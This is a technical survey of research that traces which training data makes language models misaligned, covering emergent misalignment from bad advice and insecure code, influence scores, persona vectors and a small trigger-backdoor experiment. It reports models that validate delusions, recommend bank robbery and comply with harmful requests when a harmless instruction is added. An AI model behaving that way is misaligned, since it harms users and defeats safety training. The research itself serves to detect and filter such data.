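The project first tried attribution on a single behaviour. After DPO, Olmo had started to validate the delusions of users with psychosis. A method from the work on role-play, which compares activations, gave its highest score to a training pair in which compliance was preferred to refusal. That seemed a plausible cause, but some training example will have the highest score whatever the model does. In the pair with the lowest score, refusal was preferred, and attribution couldn't explain why such pairs had failed to prevent the behaviour.

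The project therefore turned to predicting how all the values would change, using only the data and the model as it was before training. It represented each value by a vector v and each training example by a vector uᵢ, and predicted the change from their average dot product:

predicted change in a value = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · v.

It then checked whether the values with the highest predictions were the ones that rose most. There were three ways to get the vector for an example:

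| Method | What represents a training example | Uses gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation gradients | The change in activations that would lower the training loss | Yes |
| Activation differences | The preferred response's activations minus the rejected one's or, for supervised fine-tuning, the example response's minus those of the model's own response | No |
| Text embeddings | The same kind of difference between embeddings from a separate model | No |

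The method that uses gradients takes the gradient with respect to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, and compares it with a value's direction. It doesn't compute gradients for the weights, so even this method doesn't measure gradient similarity as defined at the start.

This may matter for separating values from topic. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix combines the incoming activations a with the sensitivities s of the loss to the layer's output, so the cosine between two such gradients is

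cos(a, a′) × cos(s, s′).

An activation gradient keeps only the sensitivities, s. Suppose the word "wrong" ends one sentence about hens and another about slaves. If the sensitivities have a cosine of 0.8 but the incoming activations, which reflect the different subjects, have a cosine of 0.1, the cosine of the weight gradients is the product, 0.08. A shared stance could therefore show up in activation gradients but be harder to detect in weight gradients. This follows from the formula for a single layer, and the project didn't test it.

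Most of the predictions were better than chance, and activation differences gave the most consistent results. They worked better than embeddings for DPO, while embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. Buggy code was an exception. Training on it lowered some safety-related values, and activations predicted this moderately well while embeddings didn't, presumably because the text was only about programming. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes for Olmo's DPO stage. They add that most of the change came from fewer refusals, and that their method was probably detecting this simpler trait instead of many separate values.

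DPO is of particular interest here because its gradient is already contrastive. At the start of training, the gradient for a pair is proportional to

g(preferred response) − g(rejected response).

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so much of what they share, including the topic, should cancel. Swapping them reverses the gradient exactly, so a small first step would have the opposite effect. But the effects weren't opposite over a whole training run. In the project's experiment, training on 16,000 of Olmo's pairs with the responses swapped changed the model's values more than training on the original pairs did, and more predictably, towards refusal. The project's suggested explanation is that reinforcing the safe behaviour Olmo had already learned is easier than undoing it. A gradient at the start of training can therefore show the direction in which a pair pushes the model,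 but poorly predict how far training will move it.

Other evidence suggests that training on one value affects others in a regular way. The *may research note* fine-tuned a model on one rule at a time, such as not telling white lies or not using stereotypes, and measured how well it then followed eight other rules. The similarity between two rules' directions in the model's activations predicted these effects with a rank correlation of about 0.32. For comparison, the effects measured in a different model predicted them at about 0.63. Embeddings of the rules' descriptions did significantly worse than activations, so the relation between two values in a model depends on more than how similar they sound. The note doesn't test weight gradients, but the same nine rules would make a good test of them. If gradients reflect values, the similarity between the gradients of two rules' training data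 should also predict how much learning one affects the other.

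## Harmful advice and broad misalignment

Training a language model on one narrow fault can change its behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, then produced it with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law, careers and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance was asked for ten quick ways to make money, and it began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training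 on correct advice doesn't have this effect.

Emergent misalignment helps separate values from topic because bad advice can be compared with good advice on the same question. For each subject, Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. The misbehaviour also extends to other subjects. If an example of bad career advice has a gradient similar to that of an answer recommending bank robbery, a shared subject can't be the reason. The gradients could still be similar because both texts give advice or have the same blunt style.

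### A query made from judged answers

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, uses gradients to find which pieces of bad advice cause the most misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA separately on bad advice about cars, careers and education, using 5,900 of Wang and colleagues' examples each time. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model, Qwen 3 32B, score every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned. Qwen rated more than 95% of OLMo's answers as aligned before fine-tuning, and more than 40% as misaligned afterwards.

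The same answers supplied the query, through the weighting by judged scores that Bergson provides. If sₖ is the score of answer yₖ and s̄ is the average score for that question, the query for misalignment is proportional to

Σₖ (s̄ − sₖ) g(yₖ),

summed over all the questions. Suppose three answers to a question score 1, 2 and 9. The average is 4, so their weights are 3, 2 and −5, which add up to zero. Anything that contributes equally to all three gradients therefore cancels, such as the subject of the question or the fact that the answers are in English. As with any contrastive query, a difference in manner between the good and bad answers would remain.

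Paulo and colleagues compared this query with the gradient of each training example, using the LoRA weights at the end of fine-tuning. They tried a plain cosine and a score with the EK-FAC curvature correction. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how likely a request and its response are to be harmful.

### Removing part of the bad advice

If every piece of bad advice contributed equally, it wouldn't matter which ones a researcher removed. For each ranking, Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the examples and trained the model again 12 times, with different seeds and data orders. These are the results for career advice:

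| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores thus contained information that WildGuard's didn't. Removing the most influential examples lowered the misalignment rate by only about a ninth. Removing the least influential raised it by more, so those examples must have been limiting the misalignment that the rest of the data caused. The results were similar for cars and education, and they hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. Ranking examples by length or training loss predicted little or nothing.

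These effects are clearer than most of those that Rosser and Lee found, perhaps because OLMo rarely gave misaligned answers before this fine-tuning.

### Training on small selections

A few hundred examples are enough to cause emergent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, led to slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. When they selected the 5% by influence, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% for the least influential examples to as much as 60% for the most influential. When they repeated the examples to match the number of steps in a full run, the top 1%, or 59 examples, produced most of the misalignment, while the bottom 1% barely raised the rate.

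They also divided the data into ten equal groups by score and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the most influential group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a model trained on a random group, and the one trained on the least influential group was about 20 points below. The rate generally fell across the whole ranking, though not at every step, so the scores don't just pick out a few extreme examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that some examples in a harmful dataset cause more misalignment than others.

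Training only on the lowest-scoring examples still made models misaligned, even though the same examples reduced misalignment when mixed with the rest. An example's effect therefore depends on the other examples in the training set, as with the groups of similar texts discussed earlier, and no single score can capture that dependence.

High-scoring examples may differ from low-scoring ones partly in how well they teach a model to give bad advice at all. On the training subject, models trained on the full set gave bad advice about 95% of the time, while those trained on only the least influential fifth did so slightly less than 80% of the time. A model that has learned to give bad advice on the training subject less thoroughly will probably also be less misaligned on other subjects. To check whether the scores predict anything specific to broad misalignment, researchers would have to compare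 models that give bad advice equally often on the training subject.

### Queries from one kind of question

Some of the best evidence against a shared topic as the explanation comes from Paulo and colleagues, who split the evaluation questions into three groups. The groups cover safety and harm (such as what to do about burning oil in a pan), everyday personal problems, and the model's opinions and character (such as what it would do as ruler of the world).

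A ranking based on a query from only one group still predicted misalignment on the other two. Matching the query to the evaluation questions improved the predictions only slightly. For example, answers about ruling the world helped identify which career advice would lead a model to give dangerous answers about household accidents, even though they have almost nothing to do with switching from landscaping to interior design. The gradients must therefore share something that extends across subjects.

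However, the misaligned answers in all three groups could share a careless or overconfident manner rather than a value. The task also matters to some extent, since the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers most often to the safety questions, which ask for advice as the training data does. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and evaluation prompts have a similar functional structure.

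### Good and bad advice together

The training examples described so far were all bad advice. Paulo and colleagues also trained a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice and tested how well the scores separated the two. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen piece of bad advice scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of good advice. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means every bad example scores higher than every good one.

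WildGuard, a classifier that needs no gradients, was far better than EK-FAC at finding harmful advice. EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.917, so it wrongly ranked a good example above a bad one in about one pair in 12. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998, so it made that mistake in about one pair in 5,000.

It is less clear which ranking was better at preventing misalignment. According to the main text, WildGuard could change the misalignment rate as well as EK-FAC, but also EK-FAC filters the data better. According to an appendix, misalignment rates were only slightly lower after removing EK-FAC's top 20% than after removing WildGuard's. The two methods seem to have performed about equally, with perhaps a small advantage for EK-FAC. When the researchers trained on only the 20% that either method ranked as safest, the model didn't become misaligned at all.

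All of the examples that WildGuard put in its top 20% were bad advice, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's. EK-FAC could therefore match WildGuard only if the bad advice it removed was, on average, more damaging than the bad advice WildGuard removed. How harmful a text is and how much it misaligns a model are related but different properties.

Differences in topic are unlikely to explain the AUC of 0.917, because Wang and colleagues' datasets contain good and bad answers to the same questions. But differences in wording could explain it, since bad answers may have a distinctive vocabulary. Paulo and colleagues don't report whether BM25 could separate the bad answers from the good ones.

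Their plain gradient cosines worked nearly as well as EK-FAC in the filtering tests. This is surprising, because curvature correction made a large difference in the searches of pretraining data by Chang and colleagues and by Anders and colleagues. The query may be the reason, since its weights add up to zero, which already removes much of what the answers have in common.

### What the most influential advice has in common

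Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential for harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence was moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence. Selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did, so the ratings only partly explain influence. The researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about what else makes an example influential.

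They publish the ten most and ten least influential pieces of career advice, according to EK-FAC. One of the most influential answers recommends learning COBOL or getting a certificate in typewriting to succeed in technology. Another tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to invite them to become a lead scientist. The least influential answers are mostly unhelpful rather than absurd. In one, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced training in a project-management method, and the answer recommends a beginners' course.

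The wording also differs. Six of the ten most influential answers contain "only", "solely" or "exclusively", and none of the ten least influential do. But some of the content overlaps, since both lists include answers that dismiss formal education. Twenty examples are too few to be conclusive, but they are consistent with categorical phrasing contributing to influence separately from what the advice recommends.

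Most of these answers also express no obvious moral view. Someone who recommends a typewriting certificate to a future programmer may be ignorant or joking rather than malicious. The main exception in the top ten is advice to lie about a career break with a story about undercover work for an intelligence agency.

Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than training on obviously wrong ones, which seems to contradict the correlation with wrongness. But the obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, and models trained on them more often gave satirical or absurd responses. Wang and colleagues classed these responses as incoherent rather than misaligned, which may have lowered the measured effect of the obviously wrong answers.

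#### Evidence from individual words

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the tokens in bad medical advice that contribute most to emergent misalignment. They started with a Llama model that had already become misaligned and added its LoRA changes, Δθ, to the original weights θ. Each token's score was the resulting rise in its log-probability:

log p(token, θ + Δθ) − log p(token, θ).

For a small change in the weights, this is approximately −g(token) · Δθ, where g is the gradient of the token's loss and Δθ is the sum of all the training steps. A high score therefore means that a gradient descent step on the token would move the weights partly in the same direction as training on the whole dataset did.

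The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score. Medical words had less than a sixth of the share expected from their frequency. Words that express assurance, play down a risk or generalise, such as "completely", "safe", "unnecessary" and "usually", had 2.4 times the expected share. Part of this could be because these words were less expected, as fine-tuning changes the probabilities of unexpected tokens more. When Masud and Parvez compared tokens to which the original model gave similar probabilities, these words still had high scores in Llama, but most of the difference disappeared in Qwen.

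They then trained new, smaller models on the same text but left the top-scoring 40% of tokens out of the loss. The misalignment rate fell from 8.6% to 0.4% for Llama and from 4.5% to 0.1% for Qwen. Leaving out a random 40% of tokens didn't clearly reduce the rate for either model.

This strong intervention also made the models learn less of the bad advice. Llama's perplexity on unseen bad medical answers was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. The random mask removed the same number of tokens but less of the total loss, so the comparison doesn't prove that confident wording was the cause. Masud and Parvez also trained only one model per condition and describe their work as preliminary.

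Their results still agree with the ratings by Paulo and colleagues, and with Brazilek and Dunn's finding that assertive sentences had a large effect on Llama. Confidence is an attitude towards evidence, not towards what is good or permitted. If it accounts for most of the similarity, the gradients would connect texts more by manner than by value. Comparing good but overconfident advice with bad but hesitant advice would help separate the two. The gradients should link the misaligned answers to the hesitant bad advice if the similarity is based on harm, and to the overconfident good advice if it is based on manner.

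Harmless data can also look harmful because of its form. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson, which found that the harmless examples with gradients closest to those of harmful ones were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

### Disagreement between models

If gradient similarity measured only how bad a piece of advice is, different models should rank the examples similarly. Paulo and colleagues tested ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion weights. All ten became misaligned, and in each, removing the most influential fifth of the data left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

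The rankings often differed between models. Two runs of the same model with different seeds gave rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and lower for careers and education, where some were negative. Scores from one model could still help filter data for another, but generally not as well as the second model's own scores. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families.

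These differences make it harder to argue that the scores simply reflect values. The advice is equally bad whichever model trains on it, so the scores must also reflect what each model already knows and how it represents the text. Noise in the estimates may add to the differences, but the much higher correlations between seeds suggest that it isn't the main cause.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

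The training data and the misbehaviour differ even more when models are trained on insecure code. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They collected clearly harmful answers from each model to questions that weren't about programming. Then they scored every piece of insecure code, along with 6,000 closely matched pieces of secure code, by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers, using only the last four transformer blocks and no curvature correction.

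A piece of insecure code scored higher than a secure one with a probability of 0.865 in the fine-tuned Mistral model and 0.604 in the fine-tuned Qwen model. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the probabilities were 0.431 and 0.552. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the gradients link the code to the harmful answers only after a model has become misaligned. If so, comparing gradients before training wouldn't have shown that the code was dangerous.

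The change could have another explanation, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. That alone could make the gradients of the two sets differ, whatever the code does. A model fine-tuned on the secure code would be a good control. If the secure examples scored closer to the same harmful answers in that model, the result would reflect which examples the model had seen.

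Swapping the harmful answers between models gives a further reason for caution. The fine-tuned Mistral model still separated the code well with Qwen's answers, at 0.832. But when the fine-tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's answers, the figure fell to 0.247. That is well below 0.5, so the secure code scored higher about three times out of four. Both sets of answers were harmful, so something other than harm must have reversed the order. One possible cause is the difference in the two models' writing styles. Reddy and colleagues averaged the similarity to harmful answers without subtracting the similarity to harmless ones, so their query still reflected style and format. Weighting good and bad answers written by the same model, as Paulo and colleagues did, would remove more of both.

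### Personas and pretraining documents

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that training on bad advice strengthens a character the model had already learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters among the features a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-4o's activations. A "toxic persona" feature became more active after training on bad advice. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them. OpenAI reports that, on ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional schemer.

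In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace features of this kind to documents. They compared versions of four open models trained on good answers about medicine, law and security with versions trained on bad ones, then increased features to test which caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, increasing one feature raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% after training on bad answers. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features.

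Some features responded to stories about villains or domination, which came from a few topics. Others responded to a manner of writing. Sarcasm features, for instance, were active on ironic and mocking documents about very different subjects. A model can therefore represent something like an attitude separately from topic. Since a weight gradient combines activations with the sensitivities of the loss, texts that activate the same feature could also have more similar gradients.

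Vetter and colleagues didn't compute any gradients, though, so their results can't confirm this. The results also don't show that the documents created the features. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the researchers used a public collection of web pages instead, and a document can activate a feature even if the model didn't learn the feature from it.

The fine-tuning experiments are more informative about how the form of the training data affects misalignment. The researchers turned the highest-ranking documents into answers to suitable prompts, keeping most of the original text. Training on these never produced a misalignment rate above 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on this synthetic set raised the rate in Gemma 3 to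 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Training the same model on synthetic examples based on random documents produced a rate of only 4.0%.

Content and form both mattered, although the experiment doesn't show whether the important part of the form was the question-and-answer structure or the phrasing typical of language models. Gradients could help here, because each web document now has a lightly edited version and a synthetic version with much the same subject and theme. If form affects gradient similarity as much as it affected training, the synthetic version should be considerably closer than the lightly edited one to a query made from misaligned answers.

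## Measuring influence on a concept instead of a text

An answer that shows a trait usually also contains unrelated material. If a model recommends violent revenge and also mentions privacy law, part of the answer's gradient comes from the legal content, and a search with that gradient can return harmless legal texts. Subtracting the gradients of better answers removes some of this unrelated part. *Concept Influence*, by Kowal and colleagues at FAR.AI, EleutherAI and the University of Toronto, describes another solution, which is to measure how each training example would change the activity of the trait inside the model, instead of the probability of a particular answer.

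### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector of activations, h. For many concepts, researchers have found a direction v along which activations tend to lie further when the concept is more present. The dot product v · h therefore measures how active the concept is.

One way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this for "evil", following a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, who call such directions persona vectors. The model responds to the same situations as an evil character and as a harmless one. Faced with a neighbour's lost wallet, for instance, the evil character might keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A judge model scores each response for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only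 those that pass on both. The direction is then

v = average h over evil responses − average h over harmless responses.

When Moskvoretskii and colleagues added this vector to a model's activations as it wrote, its output became more evil, so the direction affects behaviour.

*Activations as Features* (2025) describes a linear probe as a simple linear model that predicts labels from activations. To find a direction for cruelty, a researcher might label some texts as cruel and others as kind, then train the probe by fitting a vector w and a number b so that w · h + b is positive for activations h from the cruel texts and negative for those from the kind ones. The vector w is the concept's direction. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), an accurate probe may only have memorised which words go with which label, and the model may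 not use the information that the probe detects.

Both methods require someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from the activations on ordinary text. It approximates each activation vector as

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is a feature and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for all but a few features at a time. Rosser's atoms apply the same idea to gradients. People or other models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

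These names can be misleading. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of the features they found responded much more to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt than to what the prompt was about.

### From a loss to a concept

Let h(B) be the activations on a query text B at the chosen layer, treated as a single vector. The concept's activation on B is v · h(B). Let J(B) be the Jacobian, a table of how fast each entry of h(B) changes with each weight. The gradient of the concept's activation is J(B)ᵀ v, which has one entry per weight, like the gradient of a loss.

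Giving training example A slightly more importance moves the weights at the rate −H⁻¹ g(A), as in the ordinary influence function. The concept's activation on B therefore changes at the rate

influence of A on the concept = − (J(B)ᵀ v) · H⁻¹ g(A).

The only change is that J(B)ᵀ v replaces g(B), the gradient of the query's loss. A positive score means that more training on A would make the concept more active. The formula in *Concept Influence* has no minus sign, so taken literally it would reverse the ranking.

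The method still needs a query text on which to measure the concept's activation. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's answers that the judge had rated highest for the trait. The subject of these answers can still affect the scores, because Concept Influence changes only one of the two parts of a weight gradient. It makes the sensitivities depend on v instead of the answer's exact words, but the incoming activations still reflect what the answer is about.

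The substitution also removes the weights of layers after layer 20 from the comparison, because the activations at layer 20 don't depend on them. Grosse and colleagues suggested that a model computes the exact next word in its highest layers, so leaving these out might reduce the effect of shared wording even without a concept direction. Restricting ordinary influence to the same layers would show how much of any improvement comes from omitting the later ones.

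Other internal quantities can replace the query's loss in the same way. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses EK-FAC to find the training data that shaped parts of a model such as induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text.

### Cheaper scores without the Hessian or the weights

Kowal and colleagues show how a series of simplifications leads from this formula to methods that need no gradients at all. The weights up to the chosen layer affect the loss on A only through the activations h(A). For those weights, the chain rule gives

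g(A) = J(A)ᵀ r(A),

where r(A) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves

− vᵀ M r(A), with M = J(B) J(A)ᵀ.

This drops the curvature correction, so directions that many training examples share can dominate the score. The matrix M describes how a training step that changes the activations on text A also changes those on text B.

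The second simplification replaces M with the identity matrix too:

− v · r(A).

The simplified score no longer includes the query text or the weights. It assumes that a change in the activations on A carries over completely to B for every training example. Suppose one example shifts its own activations along v by 0.5 and 10% of this carries over to the query, while another shifts its own by 0.2 and 90% carries over. The true effects are 0.05 and 0.18, but the simplified score ranks the first example higher.

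Next, the method replaces the gradient with a difference between two answers to the training prompt. This gives the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already proposed for persona vectors:

v · [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)].

The reasoning is that training should move the model's activations from those of its own answer towards those of the training answer. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, because r(A) also depends on how the later layers turn activations into words. The project on Olmo 3's values used both this score and the previous one to predict how training would change the model.

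The last step leaves out the model's own answer, so it no longer has to write one for every training prompt. The result is the vector filter:

v · h(training answer).

A training answer in which the concept is very active now gets a high score, even if training on it would change little because the model would have written something similar anyway.

For 1,000 training examples, ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57.

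### Filtering four mixed datasets

Kowal and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half the examples in each dataset were bad and half were harmless. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, scored the training examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores and trained again. A judge model then rated the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

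For the concept "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Removing its highest-scoring examples lowered the model's evil score most reliably, and training on only the top 10 to 20% could make the model much more evil than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while the selected examples gave about 10.

The methods that need less compute did well when the training data was close to the behaviour under study. On opinions and medical advice, they were better than ordinary influence functions at identifying examples that made Qwen evil. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. In one of the wrong solutions, a girl with $95 can buy a $100 wallet because most shops would let her have it. This answer isn't cruel,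 so its activations may have little to do with evil, even if training on many such answers makes the model worse.

Concept Influence wasn't always the best method. The projection difference did better for sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to know which examples went beyond its usual answers. In Llama, influence functions again did worse than the methods that use a direction, although insecure code didn't make that model misaligned at all.

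The choice of query seems to have mattered more than the use of gradients. The three methods that use a direction generally agreed with one another more than the two that need little compute agreed with influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence, which both use gradients and differ mainly in the query, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets.

### An answer about revenge

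To see what kinds of text each method finds, the researchers asked the Qwen model trained on extreme opinions how it would take revenge on someone who had hurt it deeply. The model recommended a weapon from the black market and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers grouped the training examples using features from a sparse autoencoder and added up the influence of the examples in each group.

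With ordinary influence functions, the top groups had labels such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The legal terms match incidental parts of the answer, which is the problem Concept Influence was meant to solve. Its top groups concerned historical oppression and slavery, conspiracy theories, criminality and criticism of society, and nearly all of their influence came from the bad half of the data.

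This is only one query, and even the better groups have labels that describe topics. "Slavery and race relations" could cover a defence of slavery or a condemnation of it. The link to the bad half of the data suggests that the groups reflect more than topic, but they could also contain things that only the bad answers mentioned. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times that of the top group for ordinary influence, but this ratio means little because one method measures changes in an activation and the other changes in a loss.

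A follow-up experiment on the same model and dataset removed whole groups instead of single examples. Concept Influence again had a stronger effect on the evil rating. But it was better at identifying bad examples mainly after more than half of the data had been removed, and by then a perfect ranking would have removed all the bad examples.

### Choosing ordinary assistant data

The four mixed datasets are artificial, so Kowal and colleagues also used OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote to train assistants. About 2 to 3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

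They then trained only on the examples each method ranked as least evil. The vector filter, the simplest method, did best overall. With 5% of the data, the model reached the same instruction-following score of 67 and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at very small fractions of the data, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better than them above 10%.

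The vector filter's success fits the earlier pattern, since toxic conversations resemble the behaviour the researchers wanted to avoid. But the evil scores are all very low on a scale of 100. Since the score tended to rise with the amount of data, part of the benefit may come from training on less data.

### What the direction adds

Concept Influence had more information than ordinary influence because its direction came from comparing evil responses with harmless ones, while the ordinary query used only the most evil answers. A fairer comparison would have used a query that gives good and bad answers opposite weights, like the one Paulo and colleagues used for career advice.

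*Probe-Based Data Attribution* comes closer to this. It examines a habit that OLMo 2 7B picked up from DPO's preference pairs. The model sometimes obeyed a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. From 150 such prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless response, the study built a direction in the activations and a contrastive query for the gradient method LESS. It used each one to rank 378,341 training pairs, removed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model. The original model gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time, and the table shows the rates for the retrained models.

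| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Activation direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

When both methods used the same contrast, gradients were better at finding the first few thousand pairs, but activations were better for the largest removal. The study suggests that gradient scores become noisy for training pairs that are less similar to the query. Random removal produced rates from 6.7 to 8.2%, so small differences between single training runs may be noise, but the gap at 30,000 pairs is larger than that range. Ranking by activations also took about a tenth as much computation as ranking by gradients.

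A good result with a direction the researcher supplied doesn't show how gradients would group texts without one. In the earlier example with three essays, a query along the condemning direction separated the verdicts perfectly, yet the essays for and against factory farming were each other's nearest neighbours. Results from Concept Influence are evidence that gradients contain information about values, but the researcher has to specify which value to look for.

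In one small experiment, Kowal and colleagues derived the concept from the model instead of choosing it themselves. They trained a model of 33 million weights to write abuse or capital letters whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can compare models to look for features that appeared only after this training. Influence on these features separated examples with the trigger from ordinary ones with an average precision of up to 0.946, where chance is 0.5. This shows that a useful direction can come from the model, but it is little evidence about values because a trigger and a stock response are matters of wording.

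### Whether the direction follows topic

If the examples used to build a direction differ in subject as well as in the trait, the direction will include the subject. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately built directions for ten concepts from examples of which about 90% came from a single group of topics. A direction made by subtracting averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of that topic, and was 46% less effective at steering a model than one made from balanced examples. When they removed variation that the concept shared with other concepts, the cosine similarity fell to 0.071 and most of the effectiveness returned.

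This should affect persona vectors less, because the evil and harmless responses address the same situations. But the situations still determine which kinds of evil appear. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil responses into four types and found few in which someone justified harm on moral grounds, which they attribute partly to their prompts. A direction made from such responses might miss an essay that defends cruelty as a duty, even though the essay's values are as harmful as those of someone who steals from a wallet.

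A direction can also capture more than the concept it is named after. Liga and colleagues compared moral judgements with judgements about prudence, manners, beauty and evidence, using 227 pairs of short phrases and 14 models. In every model, a single direction changed all these judgements, as well as judgements of whether a thing or situation was good or bad. If the evil direction includes some of this general sense of badness, a high influence score might mean only that an example is wrong or badly done.

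This could explain some of the success on the mathematics data, where telling right answers from wrong ones is enough to separate the two halves. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that the more wrong an answer about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport was, the higher it scored on persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and scheming, although the answers contained nothing harmful.

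The same study shows that a direction can detect a property of the data without predicting what training on it will do. The researchers taught a model 12 false facts in two ways. One dataset asserted the false fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the bare assertions made the model more misaligned, but the two datasets had similar projections on all eight persona vectors the study tried. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that such screening can detect only traits chosen in advance. They didn't test influence functions, because before training there is no misbehaviour to use as a query.
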